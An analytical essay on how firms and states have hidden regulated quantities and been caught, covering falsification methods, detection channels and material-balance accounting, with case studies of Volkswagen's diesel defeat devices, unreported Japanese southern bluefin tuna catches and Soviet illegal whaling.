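# How firms and states have concealed regulated quantities, and how they were found out

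## Regulated quantities, self-reports and kinds of evidence

A regulated quantity is a measurable amount that a law, treaty or contract limits, taxes or requires someone to report. Exhaust rules cap the grams of a pollutant that a car may emit per kilometre. Fisheries agencies allocate quotas in tonnes of fish. States account for their plutonium in grams under agreements meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. Company accounts and some interest rates are similar, because investors and lenders act on figures that the firm or bank itself supplies. People have falsified all of these, in car factories, on whaling ships and in government ministries. The cases are worth comparing for how the concealers hid the true amount and how it was discovered.

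### Who holds the meter

Regulators usually start from a declaration, the figure that the regulated party reports about itself, because that party takes the measurements. The carmaker owns the test bench, the skipper sees what comes up in the net, and the plant operator runs the scales and the laboratory. Without declarations, a regulator would have to put people and instruments on every boat and in every plant, all year.

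The regulator therefore checks some results itself and relies on the company's measurements for the rest. In the United States, carmakers do most of the testing at their own facilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audits the data and tests some vehicles itself, according to its page *Testing at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory*, archived in January 2017. The US government's *How Vehicles Are Tested* reports that the EPA confirms about 15 to 20% of fuel economy results in its own laboratory, and a newer EPA page gives about 15%.

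Nuclear material gets much closer attention, but the plant operator still owns the instruments that measure it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states use nuclear material as they have promised. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the operator measures the material and keeps the ledger, a state or regional authority turns the ledger into reports, and IAEA inspectors independently verify those reports. Because the ledger depends on the operator's instruments, the inspectors test the instruments too. They watch the operator calibrate them, have the operator's laboratory measure reference standards, and take samples away for analysis.

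A recent addition to the list is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. The legal definition, in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, also includes assignments of such numbers. Developers do the counting themselves. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) tells them to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and it accepts any method of estimation that in the developer's own best judgement is accurate to within 30%. One method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days at a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation come to about 3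 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider might estimate the number of chips, but the utilisation figure is in the developer's logs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a threshold in the Act, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Five ways to falsify a declaration

**Behaving differently during the test** produces a correct reading of an untypical moment. Standardisation makes tests vulnerable to this. On the American test bench, each driving cycle prescribes the vehicle's speed second by second, which lets regulators compare cars but also makes the test easy to recognise. Inspections on a fixed schedule have the same weakness.

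**An owner can hide the whole site.** An undeclared site is a facility that its owner had to report and did not. The figures declared for other sites may still be exactly right. The IAEA distinguishes between whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Closer checks of the ledgers at declared plants test only correctness. In 1993 the agency started a programme to get better at checking completeness as well, after undeclared nuclear material was discovered at undeclared locations in states that already had comprehensive safeguards agreements.

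**Stating a false number** for a real activity at a real site takes the least preparation, but it is vulnerable to checks because any real quantity is tied to others. A skipper who reports half his catch still burned fuel and found buyers for all of it.

**Reclassifying** means recording the real quantity, perhaps accurately, under a heading that the rule does not count, as when an accountant books an ordinary expense as an investment. The headings are usually legitimate. Nuclear bookkeeping has one for "retained waste", material that the operator considers unrecoverable for now and keeps in store. This material remains under safeguards but drops out of the inventory of the area where it sits. Waste is also hard to measure. The glossary gives the expected uncertainty of a material balance as 25% for a separate waste store and 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant. A dishonest operator who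 recorded good material as retained waste would therefore make a shortfall harder to detect.

**Invented records** describe something that does not exist, such as a customer, a shipment or a bank balance, rather than misstating something real. They come with the paperwork that would normally prove it exists. An auditor who compares these documents may find that they agree perfectly because the same people produced them.

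Real cases mix these categories. A firm or state that reports a substantially false number soon has to invent records to support it. The IAEA's example of "misuse" also fits two categories, because the activity is hidden but takes place in a declared facility. An operator puts undeclared uranium into a declared reactor, irradiates it to make plutonium and then removes it.

### Five detection channels

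A detection channel is the kind of evidence that exposes a false declaration. Insiders are people from within the organisation, such as employees, internal auditors or defectors, who reveal what it hides. They can explain intent, which no instrument can measure, but someone has to know the truth and be willing to accept the consequences of telling it.

Physical traces are matter, heat or radiation that a hidden activity leaves behind and that others can measure. The concealer cannot control whether a gas drifts across a border. Accidents such as explosions and leaks also leave physical traces, which can reveal that a plant exists, and sometimes what it was making, without anyone choosing to disclose it.

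Outside records are documents held by other parties, such as suppliers, customers, banks and customs offices. Nuclear accountants routinely compare the sender's and receiver's records of a shipment. If the sender of a drum records 100 kg of uranium oxide and the receiver weighs 95 kg, the 5 kg difference goes into the books as an item to explain. The check works because different people weighed the drum at each end, so it is much weaker if one party controls both.

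A statistical anomaly is a reported figure that is implausible given other data. For example, the plutonium a reactor produces depends on the power it generated, so a declaration of very little plutonium after years of full-power running is implausible. An anomaly like this shows that something is wrong but not what, and an honest mistake can also cause one.

The last channel is inspections and audits, in which someone with a right of access counts the stock, reads the ledger or enters the premises. This channel overlaps with the others. An inspector who wipes dust from a surface and sends it to a laboratory has used her access to collect a physical trace, so the case needs both labels.

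It helps to classify evidence separately from the person who used it. A journalist who uncovers a concealment may have relied on an employee's emails, a laboratory measurement or an extract from a company register, and each offers a different lesson for anyone designing a control. Published figures often combine the two. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The edition from the association's Mexican chapter, *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), reports that 43% of the frauds were detected through tips, nearly three times as many as through the next most common method. "Tip" describes how the information arrived. A worried colleague and an unpaid supplier can both use the hotline, but the colleague is an insider and the supplier is offering an outside record. The study also covers fraud that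 people commit in their jobs, often against their own employer, so its percentages do not transfer directly to firms or states that deceive regulators.

### Balance accounting and measurement error

Inspectors and auditors share one tool that needs some arithmetic. Balance accounting checks whether opening stock plus inflows minus outflows matches what is left. Nuclear inspectors write it as an equation, which the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives in this form:

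MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the "material unaccounted for", PB the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical stock at the end. If a warehouse starts with 100 t, receives 50 t and ships 30 t, its books show 120 t. If a count then finds 110 t, 10 t are unaccounted for.

Whether those 10 t matter depends on how accurately the stock and flows were measured. If each of the four figures has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, the errors are 2 t on the opening stock, 1 t on the receipts, 0.6 t on the shipments and 2.2 t on the closing count. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.2 t. The gap is then three times its standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 500 balances. With errors of 10% each, the standard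 deviation of the gap rises to 16 t, and honest books would show a gap of 10 t or more in either direction about half the time, so the gap alone would not justify an investigation.

For things that can be counted one by one, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other result as a problem to investigate. Powders, liquids and gases never balance exactly. The agency lists the uncertainty to expect when a plant closes its books: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. These values go back to operating experience from the 1970s. Even with measurements this good, a large plant could lose a weapon's worth of plutonium within its ordinary error, because 1% of a tonne is 10 kg and a bomb needs only several kilograms.

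One remedy is to add up the gaps over many periods. The closing count of one period is the opening count of the next, so the counts in between cancel out of the sum, leaving only the first count, the last count and the errors in the flows. Random errors in the flows partly offset one another, while a steady theft adds up in full. This method fails if a scale always reads slightly low, because that bias accumulates just as a theft would.

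Balance accounting also misses two kinds of concealment, however accurate the scales are. Material from an undeclared site that was never entered in the books creates no discrepancy in them. A forger who controls every entry, including the closing count, can make the books balance exactly.

### Detection lag and the missing cases

How long a concealment lasted depends on three dates. The start is when the false reporting or hidden activity began. The first signal is the earliest credible evidence, public or known to a regulator, that something was wrong. Confirmation is when an authority or the concealer itself established the facts. The detection lag runs from the start to either the first signal or confirmation, and anyone stating it has to specify which. If a firm starts cheating in 2001, a researcher publishes implausible measurements in 2005 and the regulator proves the case in 2009,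 the lag is four years to the first signal and eight to confirmation. The period from 2005 to 2009 measures how people reacted to evidence they already had.

Some of these dates are more reliable than others. The confirmation date is usually documented. The start date often comes from the concealer's own later account, and records that would show an earlier start may no longer exist. The date of the first signal is prone to hindsight bias, because an old rumour looks like a warning once everyone knows the answer, so a signal counts only if the evidence was credible when it appeared. The ACFE's figure of 12 months for a typical fraud measures the time to detection, so it is not comparable with a lag that runs to a court judgment.

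All of this evidence comes from concealments that were discovered. Undiscovered ones may be the majority, since *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that in normal times only a third of corporate frauds come to light. The absence of undiscovered cases distorts the lags, probably downwards, because a concealment that is still running has no end date to enter in the table. It also distorts the ranking of the channels. If insiders exposed 30 of 100 concealments, physical traces exposed 10 and the other 60 stayed hidden, insiders would account for 75% of the known cases but would have exposed only 30% of all concealments.

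## Volkswagen's diesel defeat devices

Between 2009 and 2015 the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States that met the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the laboratory but emitted many times that amount on the road. Software in the engine computer recognised the official test and kept emissions low only while it lasted. American rules call this a defeat device, meaning a part of the design that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, without an accepted justification such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. The statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which the company accepted as true, is the fullest official account of who made which decisions.

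To get a certificate for a model, a carmaker submits its results from the official test and a description of every device that changes how the emission controls work. Most of the numbers Volkswagen declared were real measurements, but it left the software out of its list of devices and signed a false assurance that the cars complied.

### The test bench and the cost of clean exhaust

In the laboratory, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the driven wheels turn while the body stays in place. The driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds. The American city cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h, with frequent stops and both a cold and a hot start. Because the speeds are public, the engine's designers know how far the car will have travelled at every second of the test.

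*How They Did It*, a study by Contag, Li and other computer scientists who took the Volkswagen software apart, describes the trade-offs engineers face in meeting emissions limits. A diesel engine injects fuel into compressed air. The two mix unevenly, which produces both soot and NOx. Feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine cuts NOx sharply but produces more soot. The soot collects in a particulate filter, which the engine has to burn clean about every 500 km by running the exhaust very hot for 10 to 15 minutes. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles when the standard required 120,000.

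Smaller engines also used a NOx trap, a catalyst that stores the gas for 30 to 300 seconds. The engine must then run on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to empty the trap, which burns extra fuel and again makes soot. Larger engines instead injected a urea solution into the exhaust, which works better but requires the car to carry the fluid. Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that developed the 3.0-litre engine, cut the urea dose on the road because a bigger tank would have taken up luggage space and drivers would have needed more frequent services.

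The United States tightened its NOx limits sharply in steps from 2004, with full compliance due for model year 2007. Supervisors in Volkswagen's engine development department concluded that they could not build a diesel that met the new limits and still attracted enough buyers. Their engineers borrowed the idea of two operating modes from Audi. On 17 May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the two-mode function was "pure" cycle-beating and could "absolutely not be used" in its existing form for the American project. Lower-level engineers raised their objections with the department head that autumn. According to the Department of Justice, he decided in November to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

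### How the software recognised a test

The German supplier Bosch built the engine computer and wrote its code, and each carmaker then set the numerical constants for its own models. Contag and colleagues worked from copies of the firmware, the program stored in the computer, and from Bosch's technical documents. They got these from a Volkswagen portal for repair shops and from hobbyists who modify engines. The test detector appears in the documents as the "customer-specific acoustic condition".

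When the engine starts, the software switches to test mode if the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 m. Almost any start in an ordinary town meets these conditions, so the car begins nearly every trip with its emission controls fully working. The software then looks for evidence that no test is under way. Mistaking an ordinary trip for a test wastes a little fuel, whereas mistaking a test for an ordinary trip would make the car fail.

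Early versions of the firmware used simple limits to rule out a test, such as the time since the driver had first pressed the accelerator beyond a set point. From May 2007 the firmware also compared distance with time. For each stored test profile, it held two curves for the least and greatest distance a car on that test could have covered by each moment. Once the car's distance fell outside this range, the firmware ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip. When it had ruled out every profile (a 2009 version had seven), it switched to road mode.

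A driver on a motorway at 110 km/h covers the 17.8 km of the FTP-75 test in less than ten minutes, a third of the time the test takes, so she leaves its band early in the trip. Her car stops running clean only when she has left the other bands too, including one that fits an American highway test. A commuter in slow city traffic might stay inside one of the bands for much longer, and his car would run clean the whole time.

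In road mode the software changed the amount of fuel injected and could reduce the exhaust gas fed back into the engine. According to the plea, the resulting NOx emissions were sometimes 35 times the American standard.

In 2012 parts began to fail in Volkswagen customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system than its designers had allowed for. That July they explained this to two supervisors, using a document that illustrated how the software worked. Both supervisors told them to destroy the document. The engineers' solution was to start the cars in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test. They would also add a check on whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers on a dynamometer. Some employees objected again and asked for a decision from higher up.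 In April 2013 the head of engine development for the whole company approved the check.

Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four firmware files for the VW Passat, apparently released in December 2014. In their reconstruction, the software ruled out a test if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second. The check applied to three of the ten profiles in that version. These three had much looser bands than the older profiles, and one fitted ten official test cycles. Without the steering check, bands that loose would presumably have kept the car in test mode on many ordinary trips.

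### The firmware survey

To see how widespread the device was, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches firmware for pairs of curves used as upper and lower limits, then compares them with the published test cycles. They ran it on 963 files and completed the analysis for 924 (their introduction gives 926). The program found a potential defeat device in 406 files, or 44%. At least one profile was active in 333 of the 406. In the rest, the carmaker had set the curves so that no real trip could match them. The researchers confirmed that the detector changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation in 247 files.

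The 44% is a share of files from a repair portal and from tuning enthusiasts, so it is weak evidence about the share of cars on the road. A stored profile also doesn't prove that the car polluted more when the profile no longer matched. Some files from 2016, after Volkswagen had admitted the cheating, still contain profiles of European tests.

The program can also miss simpler tricks. The same researchers found by hand that the Fiat 500X emptied its NOx trap less often once 1,600 seconds had passed since the engine started. The Bosch documents for the car contain two parallel sets of rules, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a bench test. A plain timer relies on official tests being short and doesn't detect a test in the way Volkswagen's curves did.

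### Three cars on the road

The evidence that exposed Volkswagen's cheating came from exhaust measurements. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary traffic. The engineers checked three cars for fault codes and fitted them with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust during the drive (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They used five routes in California, covering motorway, city and mountain roads, and drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

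The car with a NOx trap emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and a car with urea injection emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, which also used urea, stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The report did not name the makes, but the plea identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagen's 2.0-litre models. The plea puts their emissions at "up to approximately 40 times" the limit, slightly above the highest figure in the university's summary.

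The same two cars passed easily on the test bench of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. On the FTP-75 test cycle, the car with the trap emitted 0.022 g of NOx per kilometre and the other emitted 0.016 g, against a limit of about 0.043 g. The car with the trap therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. A cold engine could not explain the difference, since the road tests began with warm engines, which normally produce less NOx. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusion about cheating and confined their findings to the three cars.

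Anyone with the right instruments could have tested the exhaust from these cars since they went on sale. Regulators also had reason to look, because General Motors had evaded an emissions test before. From 1991 to 1995, it had used the air conditioning in its Cadillacs as a sign that no test was under way, since the official test was then run with the air conditioning off. With it on, the cars burned a richer fuel mixture and exceeded the carbon monoxide limit. General Motors had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars. More than a decade later, the test still followed a public speed curve, and Volkswagen's engineers used that curve to detect when a car was being tested.

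Employees at Volkswagen knew about the defeat devices throughout. The statement of facts records objections in 2006, disagreements in 2007 and renewed concern about the steering check, but employees raised all of these with supervisors and did not report them outside the company.

### California's questions and Volkswagen's answers

Volkswagen learned of the road results in about March 2014. On 28 April a task force of engineers told a quality supervisor what fines per vehicle the company might face if American regulators discovered the device. Supervisors then chose to hide it while appearing to cooperate. CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests of its own. On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems for the high readings.

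Through 2014 and the first half of 2015, Volkswagen proposed supposed software and hardware fixes without disclosing the real cause of the excess emissions. It told regulators and customers that a software update in about 2014 would improve cars already on the road. The update, which customers received when they took their cars in for maintenance, also installed the steering check, which improved the defeat device.

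CARB could refuse to certify new models. In January 2015 it told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely gave that assurance on 24 March. Although CARB already suspected the company, it accepted the assurance and approved the cars the next day.

The threat to withhold approval of the 2016 models with 2.0-litre engines had more effect, and by late July supervisors were asking for briefings on it. On 18 August 2015 they approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that kept the device hidden, in the hope of getting the cars certified. At the meeting an employee ignored his instructions and explained that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted the defeat device to CARB and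 the EPA but gave the impression that he had only just learned of it. The EPA made the case public on 18 September.

The university's measurements showed that something was wrong but not why, and the explanation came from a Volkswagen employee. The statement of facts leaves unclear how close CARB's own testing had come to finding the cause by August. It does show that the employee spoke when Volkswagen badly needed a certificate, which it could get only from the regulators who were questioning it.

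The confession led to further concealment. In the days before Volkswagen's order to preserve documents took effect, an in-house lawyer told engineers to check what files they had, and several understood this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many. Volkswagen also continued to issue denials about its larger engines, stating on 2 November 2015 that it had installed no forbidden software in them. On 19 November Audi admitted to the EPA that one of three undisclosed devices met the American definition of a defeat device. Volkswagen's guilty plea brought a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion already committed to car owners and a fund to offset the pollution.

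The deception can be dated from the agreement to deceive, in May 2006 according to the plea, or from the start of sales in 2009. I take the university's report of May 2014 as the first signal. It came eight years after the agreement and about five years after the first sales. Confirmation came almost 16 months later, in September 2015.

### Other carmakers and the question of purpose

Volkswagen's device was cheating by any definition, because its only use was to recognise a test. Other carmakers' diesels also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, but whether that was illegal has been harder to settle. In England about 1.6 million claimants sued various manufacturers. The first trial covered sample vehicles built between 2012 and 2017 by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën, and Judge Sara Cockerill gave her decision on 10 July 2026.

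Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory, so high road emissions alone did not prove that a car had a defeat device. According to the High Court's own summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device has to sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. Showing that a control strategy made the controls less effective on the road was not enough. Most of the claims failed under that definition. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that three of the twenty sample vehicles were in breach, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models.

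The claimants wanted a test based on effect. Europe's written definition is very similar to the American one, which covers devices that make emission controls less effective in normal use. The claimants' law firm, Leigh Day (2026), objects that the judge used British courts' post-Brexit freedom to depart from several key decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, so the law in Britain now differs from that in much of Europe. Carmakers argue that their systems may legitimately behave differently in some conditions, and that Volkswagen's case was fundamentally different.

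The judge also considered what would follow if she were wrong about purpose. Most of the allegations would still fail, some because the device operated only outside normal driving conditions and others because the claimants had not proved that it made the controls less effective. But more devices would be unlawful, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer. The court held that claimants usually need test data as well as an analysis of the software, so a road study like the one in California would not usually be enough for an English claimant. It also found none of the methods for isolating the effect of a single setting on NOx entirely satisfactory.

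On 8 October 2026 the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal, as Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported. They can still apply directly to the Court of Appeal, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) announces that they intend to. In July Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Citroën, were also considering appeals against the findings against them, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). The court had scheduled a further trial for October 2026 to decide what compensation, if any, the car owners should receive for the breaches. That trial appears to have begun, since Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that the company argued in a London court that motorists had suffered no loss.

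## Fishing and whaling catches left out of official reports

Catches are harder to check afterward than Volkswagen's emissions figures, which engineers could test years later on cars still in use, because fish are eaten and often only the crew saw how many came aboard. The skipper records the catch and the fishing effort, such as the number of hooks set or hours spent trawling, in a logbook. Officials or buyers may weigh the fish when the boat lands them. The national fisheries agency adds up these reports and sends yearly totals to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and to an international commission if one manages the species.

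A quota based on false catch totals can deplete a stock without anyone ashore knowing why. Suppose a stock grows by 10,000 t a year before fishing and the quota is 10,000 t, which should keep it steady. If boats take 20,000 t but report only 10,000 t, the stock shrinks by 10,000 t a year, and scientists who trust the reports have to look for another cause, such as poor breeding or a change in the ocean.

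Hidden catches may also distort estimates of abundance. For fish that roam whole oceans, abundance is usually measured by catch per unit of effort, such as the number of tuna caught per thousand hooks. If crews start hiding half their fish, this figure halves, and the stock seems to have collapsed when it has not. If they report the hidden fish as another species, they distort that species' data as well.

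### Southern bluefin tuna in the Japanese markets

Southern bluefin is a long-lived, expensive tuna of the temperate southern oceans, and people in Japan eat most of the catch as sashimi. Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed on catch limits from 1985 and later set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) to manage them. The limits first constrained Japan's longline fleet in 1989, after a cut of about half. Whenever CCSBT members agreed on national shares before 2006, Japan's was 6,065 t.

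Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, describe how slowly the commission reacted to signs of cheating. Scientists had warned in the early 1990s that tight quotas gave crews a reason to under-report. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners, 40 of them identified as Japanese, in a prime fishing area that Japan had officially closed. Japan tightened some of its rules, but the commission did little to verify catches. Its scientists agreed that the true catch was uncertain but could not agree on a figure higher than the official one.

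In the late 1990s some observers noticed that Japanese markets seemed to be selling more southern bluefin tuna than all the quotas combined allowed. An analysis was submitted, then withdrawn because of doubts about the market data. In 2005 the Australian government presented a new analysis, prompted partly by documents from the country's fishing industry, and Australia and Japan agreed to commission an independent review.

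The 2006 review remained confidential, but an Australian government paper, *Japanese market update 2009* (Phillips and Begg 2009), reapplied its method to later years. The paper starts from public auction statistics, which show that Tokyo's wholesale market sold 6,722 t of frozen southern bluefin in 2006. To isolate the Japanese catch, it subtracts 436 t of farmed fish, 450 t that the statistics had counted twice, 292 t of wild imports and 16 t of fresh fish, leaving 5,529 t. The review estimated that 15% of the Japanese-caught fish went directly to wholesalers and retailers without being auctioned, which adds 976 t and brings the Tokyo total to 6,505 t.

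The same calculation for the fishing port of Yaizu gives 300 t. Together the two markets handled about 79% of sales at the 14 markets in the review, so Phillips and Begg scale the sum up to 8,618 t. They then convert this from processed to whole weight and add exports. Because dealers can keep frozen tuna for up to two years, they assign 7% of each year's sales to that year's catch, 86% to the previous year's and 7% to the year before that. For 2006 they estimate a catch of 6,950 t, of which 4,312 t was declared and 2,638 t was unreported.

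The review panel could not agree on how many fish the statistics counted twice. For Yaizu, one scenario assumed that 64.5% of sales were counted twice, and the other assumed 17%. With the lower rates, the estimate of unreported catch for 2006 rises to 3,465 t.

Polacheck and Davies put the discrepancy for 1985 to 2005 at about 178,000 t. From 1990 on, the total unreported catch was larger than Japan's total declared catch, and in some years it was more than twice as large. New Zealand's fisheries minister, Jim Anderton, told the NZ Herald, "They are selling fish they have theoretically not caught".

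The timing supports the estimate. Between 1984 and 1988, when the limits did not yet restrict the Japanese fleet, the method gives a gap of −3% or 7%, depending on the scenario. If the markets had always overstated their sales, the gap should have been large in those years too. But this check depends on the assumed share of direct sales. If 30% of the fish had bypassed the auctions instead of 15%, the Tokyo figure for 2006 would be about 7,900 t instead of 6,505 t. Polacheck and Davies point out that a higher share would also imply substantial unreported catches during most of the 1980s.

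### Japan's objections and the quota cut

Japan admitted much less than the review implied. Its report to the commission, *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season* (2006), acknowledged a catch of 7,855 t in 2005, 1,790 t over its allocation. For 2000 to 2004 it listed catches within about 230 t of the limits. The Japan Times' *Tuna conservation commission meets* (2006) reported that Japan also accused Australia of exceeding its quota. A second independent review examined Australia's tuna farms at the same time.

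In 2008 Japan challenged the assumptions behind the market estimates, using new data it had collected at Tokyo's Tsukiji market. The data suggested that farmed and imported fish made up more of the sales than the review had assumed. Wild imports might account for over 30% of frozen sales instead of 5%. That change alone would reduce the Tokyo estimate for 2006 by a quarter or more.

Phillips and Begg accepted that the shares might have changed after Japan reformed its fishery in 2006, but they thought imports on this scale would probably exceed what Japan's customs had recorded. They also found it implausible that the share of direct sales had stayed the same when everything else had changed, and asked how many wholesalers Japan had surveyed and on how many days. Their objections concern the estimates for 2006 to 2008, and a survey from those years provides little evidence about the markets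 of the 1990s.

The market data did not show who had caught the missing fish, or where. Independent observers on some Japanese boats recorded catch rates no higher than those in the logbooks. In New Zealand's waters, nearly every boat had an observer in later years. Polacheck and Davies therefore doubt that crews left fish out of their logbooks while fishing legally.

They consider two other explanations more plausible. No more than 36% of the fleet's available fishing days fell within the official season, so the boats had plenty of time to fish outside it. They could also have caught southern bluefin in a part of the eastern Indian Ocean that Japan never closed. Reported fishing there rose sharply after 1989, officially for other tuna. A gutted and frozen southern bluefin is hard to tell from a bigeye, a cheaper species. The commission's scientists thought it most realistic that 25 to 75%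 of the unreported fish came from trips that the main Japanese fleet had logged.

In October 2006 Japan accepted a southern bluefin tuna quota of 3,000 t a year for 2007–2011, down from 6,065 t, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006). A year earlier, members of the commission that manages the fishery had failed to agree on a cut of about 30% in the total catch, even though their scientists had warned that the spawning stock was declining, as Japan for Sustainability's *No Agreement Reached on Southern Bluefin Tuna Catch Reduction* (2006) reported. Japan's cut came to about 15,000 t over the five years, while the catch above national allocations from 1994 to 2005 had been around 133,000 t. Even if Japan had taken only half of that excess, the cut would have offset less than a quarter of Japan's share.

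From April 2006, Japan also gave each boat its own quota and required crews to attach a numbered tag to every southern bluefin. Crews could land the fish at only eight ports, where government inspectors checked each landing. Buyers who knowingly handled illegal fish risked up to two years in prison. The commission still compares catch documents, national reports and trade statistics every year, and CCSBT (2025) notes that reporting inconsistencies persist.

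If the unreported catches began around 1990, the first sign of them came about six years later, with the surveillance flight of 1996. Confirmation took about ten more years and is only partial, because Japan admitted the excess for only one season and the estimate for earlier years still relies on the market data.

### The Soviet whaling fleets

The Soviet Union signed the 1946 international whaling convention, which required whalers to respect catch limits, seasons, minimum lengths and protections for certain species, and to report the number, species, sex, length and position of the whales they killed. From 1948 Soviet whalers largely ignored these rules. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstruct the true catches from formerly secret industry reports, interviews with whalers and biologists, and earlier research. They find that Soviet fleets killed more than 530,000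 whales and left nearly 180,000 of them out of the reports to the International Whaling Commission (IWC).

| Ocean and species | Reported | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Antarctic, 1946–86** | | |
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
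| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| **North Pacific, 1948–79** | | |
| Sperm | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Sei | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Right | 11 | 681 |
| All species | 169,615 | 194,177 |

The Soviet reports overstated some catches, including about 8,000 Antarctic fin whales that nobody had killed. Ivashchenko and Clapham suggest that the fleets may have needed to report enough whales to account for the products they delivered. This could defeat balance accounting, because the invented legal catches would account for products from illegal ones. Another historian has suggested that over-reporting made the industry appear to reach its annual limit sooner, so that other nations' fleets went home. A quick look at the catch data did not support this.

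The whalers cheated to meet production targets that planners in Moscow set without regard to the number of whales left. Crews that met the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60% of their salary, and planners often started from one year's catch when they set the next year's target.

Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets and knew they were breaking the rules. In one secret report, inspectors recorded that the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 6,006 whales in 1966, 4,391 of them illegally, and still missed its target. In 1968 the inspectors at first imposed strict penalties, and catches fell short. The ministry then told them to work with the fleet's managers to meet the target.

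The false reports also led the IWC to adopt a harmful rule. In the North Pacific, the Soviet fleets killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported large numbers of males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 m to 9.2 m to steer them towards females, which were already more depleted. In the Antarctic, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons between 1959 and 1961. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand then ran out of whales and closed.

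Outsiders therefore had reasons for suspicion. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the IWC knew about Soviet illegal whaling but probably did not know how extensive it was. Two historians calculated in 1982 that the Soviet Union spent 2.4 times as much producing whale oil as it would have paid to buy it. They did not know that the catch data they used were false, and the missing whales made the fleets look less productive than they were. An unprofitable fleet was not unusual in a planned economy.

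The Soviet Union opposed international observers on whaling ships for years, until the IWC introduced them in 1972. Large-scale illegal catches ended, but smaller ones continued. In that first year the Soviet fleets still killed at least 17 blue whales, a protected species, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. A catcher boat with a forbidden whale would radio ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer. The factory crew needed about half an hour to cut up the whale beyond recognition.

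The true figures survived because Soviet biologists sailed with the fleets, recorded what they saw and kept the records. Publishing such data was a crime, but some of the biologists wrote in a secret 1962 report that three humpback stocks had been almost completely wiped out.

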